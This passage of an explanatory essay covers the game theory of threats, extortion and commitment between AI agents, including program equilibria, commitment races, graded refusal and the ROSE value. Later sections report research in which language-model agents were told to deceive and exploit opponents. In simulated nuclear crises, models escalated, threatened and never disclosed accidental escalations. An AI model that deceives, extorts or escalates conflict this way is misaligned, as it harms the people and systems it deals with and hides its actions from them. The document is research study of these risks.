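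Always defecting is a poor fixed policy, however, because it holds the extortioner to a payoff of 1 whatever the extortioner demands, so the extortioner gains nothing by demanding less. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for "unbending" policies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. One of their examples is a generous policy that keeps its own payoff twice as far below 3 as the other player's. The table gives the average payoffs per round.

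| Target's fixed policy | Extortioner insists on χ = 3 | Extortioner settles for χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Target 1.91, extortioner 3.73 | 3 each |
| Always defect | 1 each | 1 each |
| Unbending | Target 1.40, extortioner 2.20 | 3 each |

Only the unbending policy gives the extortioner a reason to become fair. Compared with conceding, it lowers the target's payoff by 0.51 a round, while always defecting lowers it by 0.91. Training may still help find policies of this general type. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a reciprocal strategy, based on the last two rounds, that outperformed a wide range of others.

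The unbending policy pays only if enough extortioners respond to it. Suppose a share *a* of them soon settles for χ = 1 and the rest never change. Compared with conceding, the target gains 1.09 a round against the first group and loses 0.51 against the second. Over a long relationship, refusal is better only if

*a* > 0.51 / (0.51 + 1.09),

or about 32%. An agent could limit its losses by giving up after a while, but an extortioner that knew this could wait.

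Even extortioners that can adapt don't always do so. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which people played the extortioners, and some players could win a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners. The partners often refused to cooperate, which lowered both sides' payoffs. The extortioners still didn't become more cooperative between the first 30 rounds and the last 19, and extortion was profitable when the bonus was included.

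An extortionate program that can't adapt may still have an owner who can replace it. An owner who cares about earnings, and not about beating the other side, has a reason to replace the program on seeing it earn 2.20 when a fair one would earn 3. But owners may not put earnings first. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, people voted for representatives who got other groups to contribute more than the voters' own groups did.

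Whether one player can replace the other also matters. In one treatment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the stronger player could have a partner replaced. Stronger players who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and their partners' earnings fell from 22.1 cents to 16.1. An AI agent is in the same position as these partners if its customers can easily switch to a more compliant competitor, and a policy of refusing may only get it replaced.

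## Programs that read each other's code before choosing

An agent built to refuse threats still has to convince threateners that it will refuse. Software has an unusual advantage in doing this because its owner can publish the code. Game theorists study this with program games, in which programs play for their owners and read each other's code before choosing a move.

### How a program game works

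A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each principal submits a program without seeing the other's. Each program then receives the other's text as input, and its output counts as its principal's move. In *49* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system it uses to decide where its money goes.

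A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner would gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the term and gave this program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a version of an idea from the 1980s:

```
if the other program's text is identical to this one's: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

If both owners submit this program, the texts match and each owner gets 3 points under the payoffs from the previous section. An owner who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable even in a single round, which isn't possible in the ordinary game.

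The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. If one owner typed an extra space, or wrote "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", two programs with the same purpose would defect against each other. A version in C++ would also defect against a version in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. The owners would have to agree on a text beforehand, which strangers usually can't do.

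Looser checks on the text are easy to fool. On AXRP, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He remembers that the winner contained those words but defected anyway. Similarly, a threatener that searched a shop's code for the phrase "never pay" would not learn whether the shop would actually refuse to pay.

### Proofs and simulations instead of matching text

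A more robust program responds to what the other program does, however its owner wrote it. One way is to look for a proof, an approach that *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced:

```
search for a proof, up to some maximum length,
    that the other program cooperates with this one
if the search succeeds: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Nobody can exploit this program, because it cooperates only after proving that the other side will too. Two copies of it cooperate with each other, although each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. Let S be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If there is a short enough proof of S, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system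 can prove this from the code alone, so by the theorem it can also prove S. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate. The original version searched for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* showed that a limited search also works if the limit is high enough.

The alternative is to run the other program and see what it does. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed this version:

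```
with a small probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the other program against this one and copy its move
```

Two such programs simulate each other in turn, and without the first line they would never stop. If ε is 1%, the chain of simulations averages about 100 levels. The program at the bottom cooperates, and each program above copies the one below it. An opponent that always defects gains little from the 1% chance, averaging 1.04 points compared with 3 if it cooperated.

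Owners don't have to agree on one of these methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other, while the text-matching program cooperates with neither kind.

Simulation is probably the more practical method for AI agents. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output, whereas simulating the network only requires running it. But the simple version fails with three players, because each simulation usually starts two more, so the number of simulations keeps growing. They solved this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers.

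### The threat game between readable programs

In the shop example, the threatener demands $100, an attack costs the shop $500, and carrying it out costs the threatener $20. Flat refusal is a one-line program that ignores the threatener's code. The threatener might submit a selective program, which threatens only targets that would concede, or an indiscriminate program, which threatens every target and attacks after every refusal. A selective program could identify its targets by proving that they would concede or by running their programs on a pretend threat.

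Besides always refusing or always conceding, the shop could use a discriminating program, which reads the threatener's code and concedes only if the threatener is indiscriminate. The table gives the shop's payoff first.

| | Shop always refuses | Shop always concedes | Shop is discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective threatener | 0, 0 | −100, +100 | 0, 0 |
| Indiscriminate threatener | −500, −20 | −100, +100 | −100, +100 |

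Flat refusal and the selective threatener form a program equilibrium in which no threat occurs. The shop gets 0, its best possible result, and would lose $100 by switching to a program that always concedes. The threatener can't get more than 0 from a shop that always refuses, and it would lose $20 by attacking.

Conceding and the indiscriminate threatener also form an equilibrium. The threatener gets $100, its best possible result. The shop can't do better by submitting a different program, because the threatener's program would ignore the change and the shop would still lose either $100 or $500.

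Even simple programs can sustain these equilibria. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that any equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomizes is still an equilibrium when the players submit programs that always make the same moves. Readable code makes the policies credible. If nobody can change the line of code that launches the attack, a shop that has read it can't dismiss the threat as empty.

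Against any given threatener program, the discriminating program does at least as well for the shop as the simpler programs, and it saves $400 compared with refusing an indiscriminate threatener. But a threatener that expects to meet it will submit the indiscriminate program and earn $100 instead of nothing. Flat refusal deters threateners because it doesn't respond to their code, so a shop may be better off not reading that code. Readable code stops ordinary threateners from pretending to be attackers that would strike anyway, but they can still turn themselves into such attackers with a line or two of code.

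### What the folk theorem allows

Many outcomes besides these two are possible. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" showing that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some choice of moves, possibly random, produces them on average. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the proof, every player submits the same program, which contains a plan for everyone and a punishment for each player. The programs follow the plan if all the texts match, but if one player's text differs, the others punish that player.

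In the shop example, the threatener can make sure the shop loses at least $100 by threatening indiscriminately, and if the shop refuses to pay, the threatener gains nothing. In one equilibrium, the threatener makes a threat in half of all encounters and the shop always pays, so the shop loses $50 on average. Other equilibria include attacks. Suppose the plan is for the threatener to make a threat half the time and for the shop to refuse one threat in ten at random. Then 5% of encounters end in an attack, and on average the shop loses $70 and the threatener gains $44. Both would do better if the shop never refused, but neither can gain by changing its program, because any change triggers the punishment. If the threatener could also choose the size of its demand, it could take almost $500, since the shop would rather pay $499 than suffer the attack.

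The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these equilibria over another. This is less of a problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria among eight programs and simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended up fully cooperating. A similar process may not protect the shop, because the equilibrium without threats is the shop's best and the threatener's worst.

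Simulation doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the shop's program usually simulates the threatener's and concedes if it would attack, while the threatener's program usually simulates the shop's and makes a threat if it would concede. So that the simulations end, each program also needs a small chance of acting without simulating, in which case the shop's program refuses and the threatener's attacks any shop that doesn't pay. A chain of simulations is then about equally likely to end in a refusal or an attack, and that ending determines what every program earlier in the chain does. Because the two programs run separate chains, about a quarter of encounters combine a threat with a refusal, and the threatener attacks. Either owner would do better by submitting a fixed policy instead, which brings back the original contest.

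Owners can also miss every equilibrium because each is too optimistic about the other. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each owner gets 3 points for meeting in their own favourite slot, 1 for meeting in the other's and 0 if they don't meet. A flexible program would insist on its owner's slot unless the other program never gives way. If each owner thinks the other will probably submit this flexible program, each does best to submit one that never gives way, and the meeting doesn't happen. (Their remedy is a program that renegotiates after such a clash.) Likewise, a shop that expects selective threateners may submit flat refusal, while a threatener that expects discriminating shops submits the indiscriminate program. The result is the −500, −20 cell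 of the table.

### Who commits first

In the cases so far, both owners submit their programs at the same time. If one owner's program is already final, reading it before choosing their own doesn't help the other owner. As with other commitments, whoever commits first has the advantage.

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect AI agents to compete to be first. An agent might, for example, flood the network so that other agents' commitments don't arrive. The researchers draw on experience with blockchains, where traders submit their orders as small programs. Whoever arranges the orders can simulate them beforehand and insert their own order just ahead of another trader's, at that trader's expense.

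A refusal policy could be similarly vulnerable if a threatener learned of it before it became binding, because the threatener could use that time to commit itself to attacking. It is probably safest for an owner to announce the policy only once it is in force.

### When a program cannot analyse the other

A program may be unable to predict what the other program will do, because the code is too long or because the decision comes from a neural network. The result then depends on what each program does by default. Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem of this kind in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They matched a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove that the other cooperates, against a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. The suspicious program defects and the trusting one cooperates, regardless of the maximum length of proof each can search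 for.

The argument uses a symmetry. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns the suspicious program into the trusting one and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since nobody can exploit the suspicious program, it must be the one that defects.

A threatener also needs a default for targets whose code it can't read. It will leave them alone if it makes threats only after proving that the target would concede, but it will threaten them if it holds back only after proving that the target would refuse. To choose between these defaults, it has to estimate how likely unreadable targets are to concede, and in the shop example it will threaten them if the chance is above one in six. A target therefore benefits from making its refusal easy to verify. A separate one-line rule is much easier to verify than a tendency somewhere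 inside a large neural network. A target that concedes whenever it can't rule out an attack also gives threateners a reason to make their own code unreadable.

Even short programs can be hard to analyse. A threatener that looks for a proof that its target will concede does not threaten a refuser, because it finds no such proof. Another program may need to prove that this search fails, and that proof could be longer than any the search itself considered. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues could not determine the outcomes of several pairings.

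Other tests gave each program only partial information about its opponent, as a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. In one set of these tests, programs cooperated if they were at least 80% sure of facing a suitable partner. With this rule, full cooperation became possible when the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but at 47% every equilibrium was mutual defection. Programs that required certainty needed full information to cooperate.

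Partial information about a program is useless if its owner can change what the program does without changing what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if both owners can do this, the outcomes are the same as in the original game, at least when the owners don't choose their programs at random. Testing an agent on sample threats has this weakness, since its owner could make it respond differently to any threat outside the sample. Published code has a similar problem unless the owner can show that the agent actually runs it.

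### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Many AI agents are now built on language models, which can read and write code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they also scrambled the variable names. Models did worse on programs that used random numbers.

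That would barely be enough for deterrence in the shop example. Suppose half of all shops refuse and a threatener classifies both kinds with 88% accuracy. When it classifies a shop as a refuser, it has an 88% chance of being right, only slightly above the five-sixths (about 83%) needed to deter it. The model is well over a year old, so current ones would probably score higher. But the test programs came from a public research library, and code written to mislead could be harder to read.

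In about two months, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues. Proving how a program will behave from its code therefore looks more practical for short programs, though not yet for neural networks.

In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the open model Kimi K2 write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. Over ten stages, each agent in a pair rewrote its program after seeing its opponent's code from the previous stage, and the programs could also read each other while running. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not score much better than them.

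The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents shifted towards simple rules like tit-for-tat, which respond only to moves. But a language model judge classified more than 90% of the later programs as reacting to something in the opponent's previous code. The agents read each other's code between stages, when they could still change their own programs. Used this way, readable code helps an agent adapt to its opponent but doesn't commit it to anything.

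The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate which type of agent would spread. In the coin game, the simple payoff-maximisers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-honest population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so readable code did not lead to a single outcome there either.

Neither game included threats, and neither did the experiments in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In those experiments, o4-mini read the other player's program and repeatedly improved its own in response. Both players always wanted the same outcome. They reached the best result almost immediately in three simple coordination games, but their scores were unstable in a harder task, gathering food on a grid. Writing the best response to the other player's code works well when interests coincide, but in the threat game, an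 agent that did this would read an indiscriminate threatener's code and write a program that concedes.

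## When two agents both commit not to yield

The refusals described so far relied on something that held the agent to its policy, such as a contract, a reputation or a fixed line of code. Some decision theorists argue that a well-designed agent would refuse threats without any such device, just by reasoning correctly. But a threatener can use similar reasoning to commit to attacking, and if neither side yields, both get their worst outcome.

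### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

Under causal decision theory, the standard account in philosophy and economics, an agent compares what each available act would cause. If it faces a threat that another agent is committed to carrying out, it gives in, because refusing would leave it worse off. Under updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent instead chooses a policy, which is a full plan of what to do in every situation. It picks the policy that would have been best to choose before it learned which situation it was in, and follows that policy even when departing from it would lead to a better outcome.

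*Ultimatum game* (2016), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the difference with a game in which a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. Offers are in whole dollars, and the players can predict each other's reasoning. A causal responder gets $1, because the proposer knows that it will accept anything. An updateless responder gets $9 from a causal proposer, because the proposer knows that the responder would reject anything less.

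As before, refusing costs the shop less than paying only if fewer than a fifth of threateners attack anyway. An updateless agent therefore refuses only if it believes, before any threat arrives, that over 80% of threateners will predict its refusal and leave it alone. It doesn't revise this policy when a threat arrives, so a mistake in those starting beliefs can be expensive.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a related problem, in which one of two people on an island enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. Then the master forgets this and demands a coconut, the slave refuses, and the master blows them both up. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it when the master demanded the coconut. This distinction doesn't help much in designing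 an agent, because if others can read the agent's code and see that it would give in, they will keep threatening it.

### The threatener's version of the argument

A threatener can also choose its policy before it knows which target it will face. Suppose some targets predict its policy and pay if it has committed to attack, while others refuse whatever it does. By the deterrence threshold, committing is worthwhile for the threatener if more than one in six targets respond to its policy by paying. The shop's commitment is worthwhile only if over 80% of threateners respond to the shop's policy.

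Both can easily hold such beliefs at once. If the shop puts the share of responsive threateners at 85%, it expects to lose $75 by refusing, which is less than $100. If the threatener puts the share of responsive targets at 30%, it expects to gain $16 by committing. Both then commit and the threatener carries out the attack, although each has reasoned correctly from its own beliefs.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) argues that smart agents would rarely threaten one another. A commenter objected that threateners have as much reason to ignore what targets do as targets have to ignore what threateners do. The commenter allowed that something, such as cooperation between targets, might tip the balance towards refusal, but thought other factors could tip it the other way.

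### Racing to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this pressure could lead AI systems to commit much too early. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might yield and they give in to any credible threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

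Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows rather than on when each commits. An agent that already knows of the other's commitment will adapt to it, so each does better to commit before learning much about the other. Both would gain if they both thought for longer, but an agent that waits while the other commits is worse off.

Two well-meaning agents can still make incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, the other to demands above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which are two standard definitions of a reasonable division. Suppose they have 100 hours of computing time to share, and one of them can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky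 solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have used, or about 67 hours for the larger user and 33 for the smaller. If the larger user insists on 67 and the smaller on 50, each regards the other as a bully. They may not discover this until they meet years later, when neither can back down.

Kokotajlo holds these claims tentatively and answers several objections. One is that people today rarely carry out threats that would also hurt themselves. Kokotajlo replies that programs can bind themselves more firmly and credibly than people can, and that powerful AI systems may be hard to retaliate against and care less about their reputation. (Simulated crises between language models provide some evidence on whether they escalate.) Another objection is that a clever agent would foresee the disaster. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit is strongest early on, when the agent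 has thought least.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to avoid commitment races. Soto (2024) disagrees in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, arguing that updateless agents with different starting beliefs can settle on incompatible policies, and that greater intelligence won't help if they have decided not to adapt to what they learn about each other. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but that the usual arguments for expecting this are overconfident.

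*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could escape another agent's influence by committing before simulating that agent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the proposal and claimed only that it might keep a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

Racing to commit first makes sense only if the other agent yields to commitments it discovers. The learning experiments described earlier suggest that ordinary training on payoffs produces agents that do yield, so this condition seems realistic for at least some AI agents.

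### Two agents that each lock in 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Because it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment. The commitments are incompatible because no division gives both of them 60%.

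Suppose that agents A and B split a resource evenly if neither commits, that the other accepts 40% if only one commits, and that the whole resource is destroyed if both commit. The table gives A's share first.

| | B locks in 60% | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in 60% | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A stays flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If exactly one agent locks in, neither can gain by changing its choice. But the agents are alike, so nothing determines which one locks in. In another equilibrium, both choose at random. Let *c* be the probability that the other agent locks in. Locking in gives an agent 60(1 − *c*) on average, and staying flexible gives it 40*c* + 50(1 − *c*). These are equal when *c* is 0.2, so each agent locks in a fifth of the time. They clash in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of meetings, and each averages 48 instead of the 50 it would get if neither could commit.

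Larger demands make this much worse. If the agents can lock in a share *d* instead of 60%, the same calculation gives

*c* = 2*d* − 1.

When agents demand 80%, each commits 60% of the time, 36% of meetings end in conflict, and the average payoff falls to 32. When they demand 90%, 64% of meetings end in conflict.

The 4% figure assumes that each agent has estimated the other's behaviour correctly, so it isn't a forecast. In the 60% game, an agent does best to lock in if it thinks the other has less than a one in five chance of doing so. Two agents that both think the chance is one in ten will therefore clash every time.

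The risk of a clash also depends on when the agents commit. If verification took an hour and each agent committed at a random time during the same day, unless it had already seen the other's commitment, about 8% of pairs would clash. But each wants to be first, so both are likely to commit within the first few minutes, before either can verify the other's commitment. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, found a similar problem in a model where one player claims resources and the other sees the claim imperfectly. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and noisier observation makes it more likely. In a repeated game, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant also sees the signal that the responder acts on, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it.

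Making a clash less destructive doesn't necessarily help. If each agent got 20 from a clash instead of 0, and both knew this in advance, each would commit a third of the time. Clashes would rise from 4% to 11% of meetings, and each agent's average payoff would fall from 48 to about 47.

The obvious solution is for each agent to promise to withdraw its demand if it sees a clash. If both make this promise, they can fall back to 50 each. But suppose B knows that A will withdraw. B can then lock in 60% unconditionally, or 90%, and A will take whatever is left. A's promise to withdraw is in effect a promise to concede, and it invites higher demands. As the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, an agent that foresees this may decide to keep its commitment unconditional. (Renegotiation programs try to avoid the problem by keeping the original demands and changing only what happens after a clash.)

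Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting AI systems' power to make commitments. The limit would have to apply to both sides, because if only one agent gives up this power, it can get only 40 from an agent that has committed not to yield.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

If an agent rejects every offer below its fair share, it gets nothing from a partner who thinks a fair offer is one cent lower, but if it accepts everything, it will receive the lowest possible offers. Yudkowsky's rule, a form of graded refusal, is a compromise in which the agent always accepts offers it considers fair and accepts each unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making it.

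Suppose $5 out of $10 is fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6 for itself. If the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, the proposer averages slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to offer $5. The table compares the rule's acceptance probabilities with people's acceptance rates in an experiment Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer out of $10 | Acceptance rate under the rule | Responder's average under the rule | Acceptance rate among people | Proposer's average with people |
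|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | just under 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | just under 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | just under 63% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | just under 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense when some responders are lenient. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 out of $10 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, just less than the $5 from an even split. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts 90% of the time, the proposer averages over $5 and the low offer is profitable again. A rule that only just removes the profit therefore works only if nearly everyone follows it.

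In the lock-in example, an agent that demands 60% from a graded refuser averages slightly less than 50%, so it gains nothing by committing first. The refuser averages 33% instead of the 40% it would get by conceding. Graded refusal can't help once both agents have locked in their demands.

Graded refusal is less useful against threats. In general, the agent should accept with a probability just below

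(*F* − *R*) / (*D* − *R*),

where *F* is what the other side would get from a fair outcome, *D* is what it gets if the agent accepts, and *R* is what it gets if the agent refuses. For the $4 offer, this is 5/6. For the threat against the shop, *F* is 0, *D* is 100 and *R* is −20, which gives 20/120, the deterrence threshold again, so the shop would still have to refuse more than five threats in six. A refusal costs this threatener only $20, whereas it costs a proposer its whole share. The shop also needs to know the threatener's payoffs, and Samin advises refusing outright if it doesn't.

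### When ideas of fairness differ

Graded refusal wastes value whenever two agents honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose A considers an even split fair, while B thinks it deserves 60%. If B offers A 40%, A accepts just under 83% of the time, so about one deal in six fails. If A offers B 50% instead, B applies the same rule and accepts just under 80% of the time. *Probabilistic Negotiation* stresses that refusal, though it loses the deal, isn't meant as retaliation, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

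Yudkowsky's earlier version of the idea used compromise instead of chance. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), two agents get 8 points each if they fail to agree. The first thinks 12 points each is fair, and the second thinks 11 for the first and 13 for itself is fair. They could settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Both get less than under either proposal, so neither profits from a biased idea of fairness, but both get more than the 8 points they would get without an agreement.

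Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful variant in the comments, in which each agent gets what the other considers its fair share, here 11 and 12. Another commenter objected that the second agent could then say the first deserved almost nothing and still get 12. Some penalty is needed to discourage this, and the penalty causes the waste. Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste entirely and give agents no incentive to lie about their preferences. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later gave Yudkowsky's idea a more general mathematical form, in which each player has a set of outcomes that it considers fair.

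Repeated offers cause another problem. If a rejected proposer can try again, it can start by offering $1. The responder accepts about half the time. If it refuses, the proposer offers $5, so on average the proposer gets about $7 and the responder about $3. One remedy, from the discussion of Samin's post, is for the responder to reject every offer until the proposer has made its best one, and only then to accept or reject at random. This works only if the responder can tell which offer is the best.

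The agent also has to decide when to apply the rule. Anyone would get out of the way of a rolling boulder, because refusing wouldn't stop boulders from rolling. A threatener therefore gains by seeming just as unresponsive to refusal, or by sending a representative with no authority to negotiate. Yudkowsky's answer depends on where the obstacle came from. If somebody designed a robot to accept nothing below $9, the agent should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, but it shouldn't refuse a field's grain because the amount is unfair. This seems right in principle, but a program's code may not show why somebody wrote it that way.

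Yudkowsky proposed the rule informally, without deriving it from a decision theory. Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* applies the rule to voters bargaining with a presidential candidate, and likewise admits that the theorems behind it still lacked proofs.

### The ROSE value

Graded refusal needs a definition of a fair division. In 2022, a researcher writing as Diffractor introduced one called the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which is designed to give agents little reward for their power to hurt each other.

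An older solution, the cooperative-competitive or CoCo value, rewards that power directly. It starts from what would happen if each player tried to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. In the shop example, the threatener would attack, because losing $20 while the shop loses $500 puts it $480 ahead. Under the CoCo value, the shop pays half of this, $240, to avoid the attack. If the attack would cost the shop $5,000, the payment rises to $2,490.

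The ROSE value instead averages two cases, one for each player moving first. The first player chooses its action and pays the other just enough to cooperate. For two players who can pay each other, a player's value is

½*T* + ½(*S* − *S*′),

where *T* is the largest total the two can achieve together, *S* is the most this player can extract by moving first, and *S*′ is the most the other can extract by moving first. To find *S*, take the best total available after the player's action and subtract what the other player could get by responding selfishly. The player chooses the action that makes this difference largest.

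Suppose the threatener must choose either to attack or not to attack, regardless of what the shop does. Attacking would reduce the total payoff by $520 and the shop's payoff by $500, so the threatener would lose $20. It therefore does better not to attack, and extracts nothing. *T*, *S* and *S*′ are all zero, so the shop pays nothing, however destructive the attack would be.

Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still work to some extent. Suppose the threatener can start a program that attacks unless $100 arrives. If the threatener moves first, the shop pays $100. If the shop moves first, it commits to not paying and the threatener leaves it alone. The shop pays $50 on average across the two orders, whether the attack would cost it $500 or $50,000. But a threatener with a more destructive attack could demand more, so the ROSE value reduces the profits from such extortion without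 eliminating them.

The ROSE value also adds another standard for agents to disagree about. In the example of the 100 hours of computing time, it gives the larger user 75 hours, compared with 67 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 50 under Nash. If the larger user insists on 75 and its partner is a graded refuser that considers 50 fair, about a third of their deals fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that even advanced AIs might not agree on a single standard. Two agents that both use ROSE could still disagree, because some games in which players can't pay each other have several ROSE solutions. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which solution to use, and expects each round to leave less to disagree about, but hasn't proved that it would.

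## Language models facing threats in simulated crises

In theories of commitment, agents choose their policies deliberately. Many of today's AI agents, however, run on language models, which acquire habits in training that perhaps nobody chose. Researchers have begun placing these models in simulated conflicts and recording how they make and respond to threats.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

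On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then wrote a public signal and chose a private action. The signal stated what the model intended to do and could include a conditional threat. It chose the action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. Models didn't have to do what they signalled. Claude and GPT-5.2 did so on roughly three-quarters of turns, and Gemini on half.

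The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright.

Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, the lowest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would substitute an option one to three steps higher on the menu. The simulation told only that model that the escalation was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation was unintended, but none ever did.

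All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser option that an accident escalated to all-out war. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the nuclear part of the menu had only nine steps, so an accidental jump of up to three steps covered much of it.

### How opponents responded to threats

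Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of these threats and held steady or escalated after the rest.

Payne concludes that threats provoked opponents more often than they produced compliance. These rates are hard to interpret unless we know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If they de-escalated on a quarter of those turns too, the threats may have had no effect. Some of the apparent retaliation may also have been accidental.

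Models de-escalated only by choosing less forceful actions. Eight of the available options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 choices, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 7% of choices.

The models never conceded but kept threatening each other, probably because they didn't need concessions. A country gained territory by acting more forcefully than its opponent, whether or not the opponent agreed. Many of the threats were therefore closer to warnings about what a country would do anyway, and refusing to give in doesn't deter those.

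The rules also gave the models little reason to concede. A nuclear strike wore down the target's forces, but territory decided the winner, and conceding meant losing more territory. In the shop example, by contrast, paying $100 saves $500. Payne's scenario descriptions also discouraged concessions. In one, each leader learned that backing down would make allies defect to the other side.

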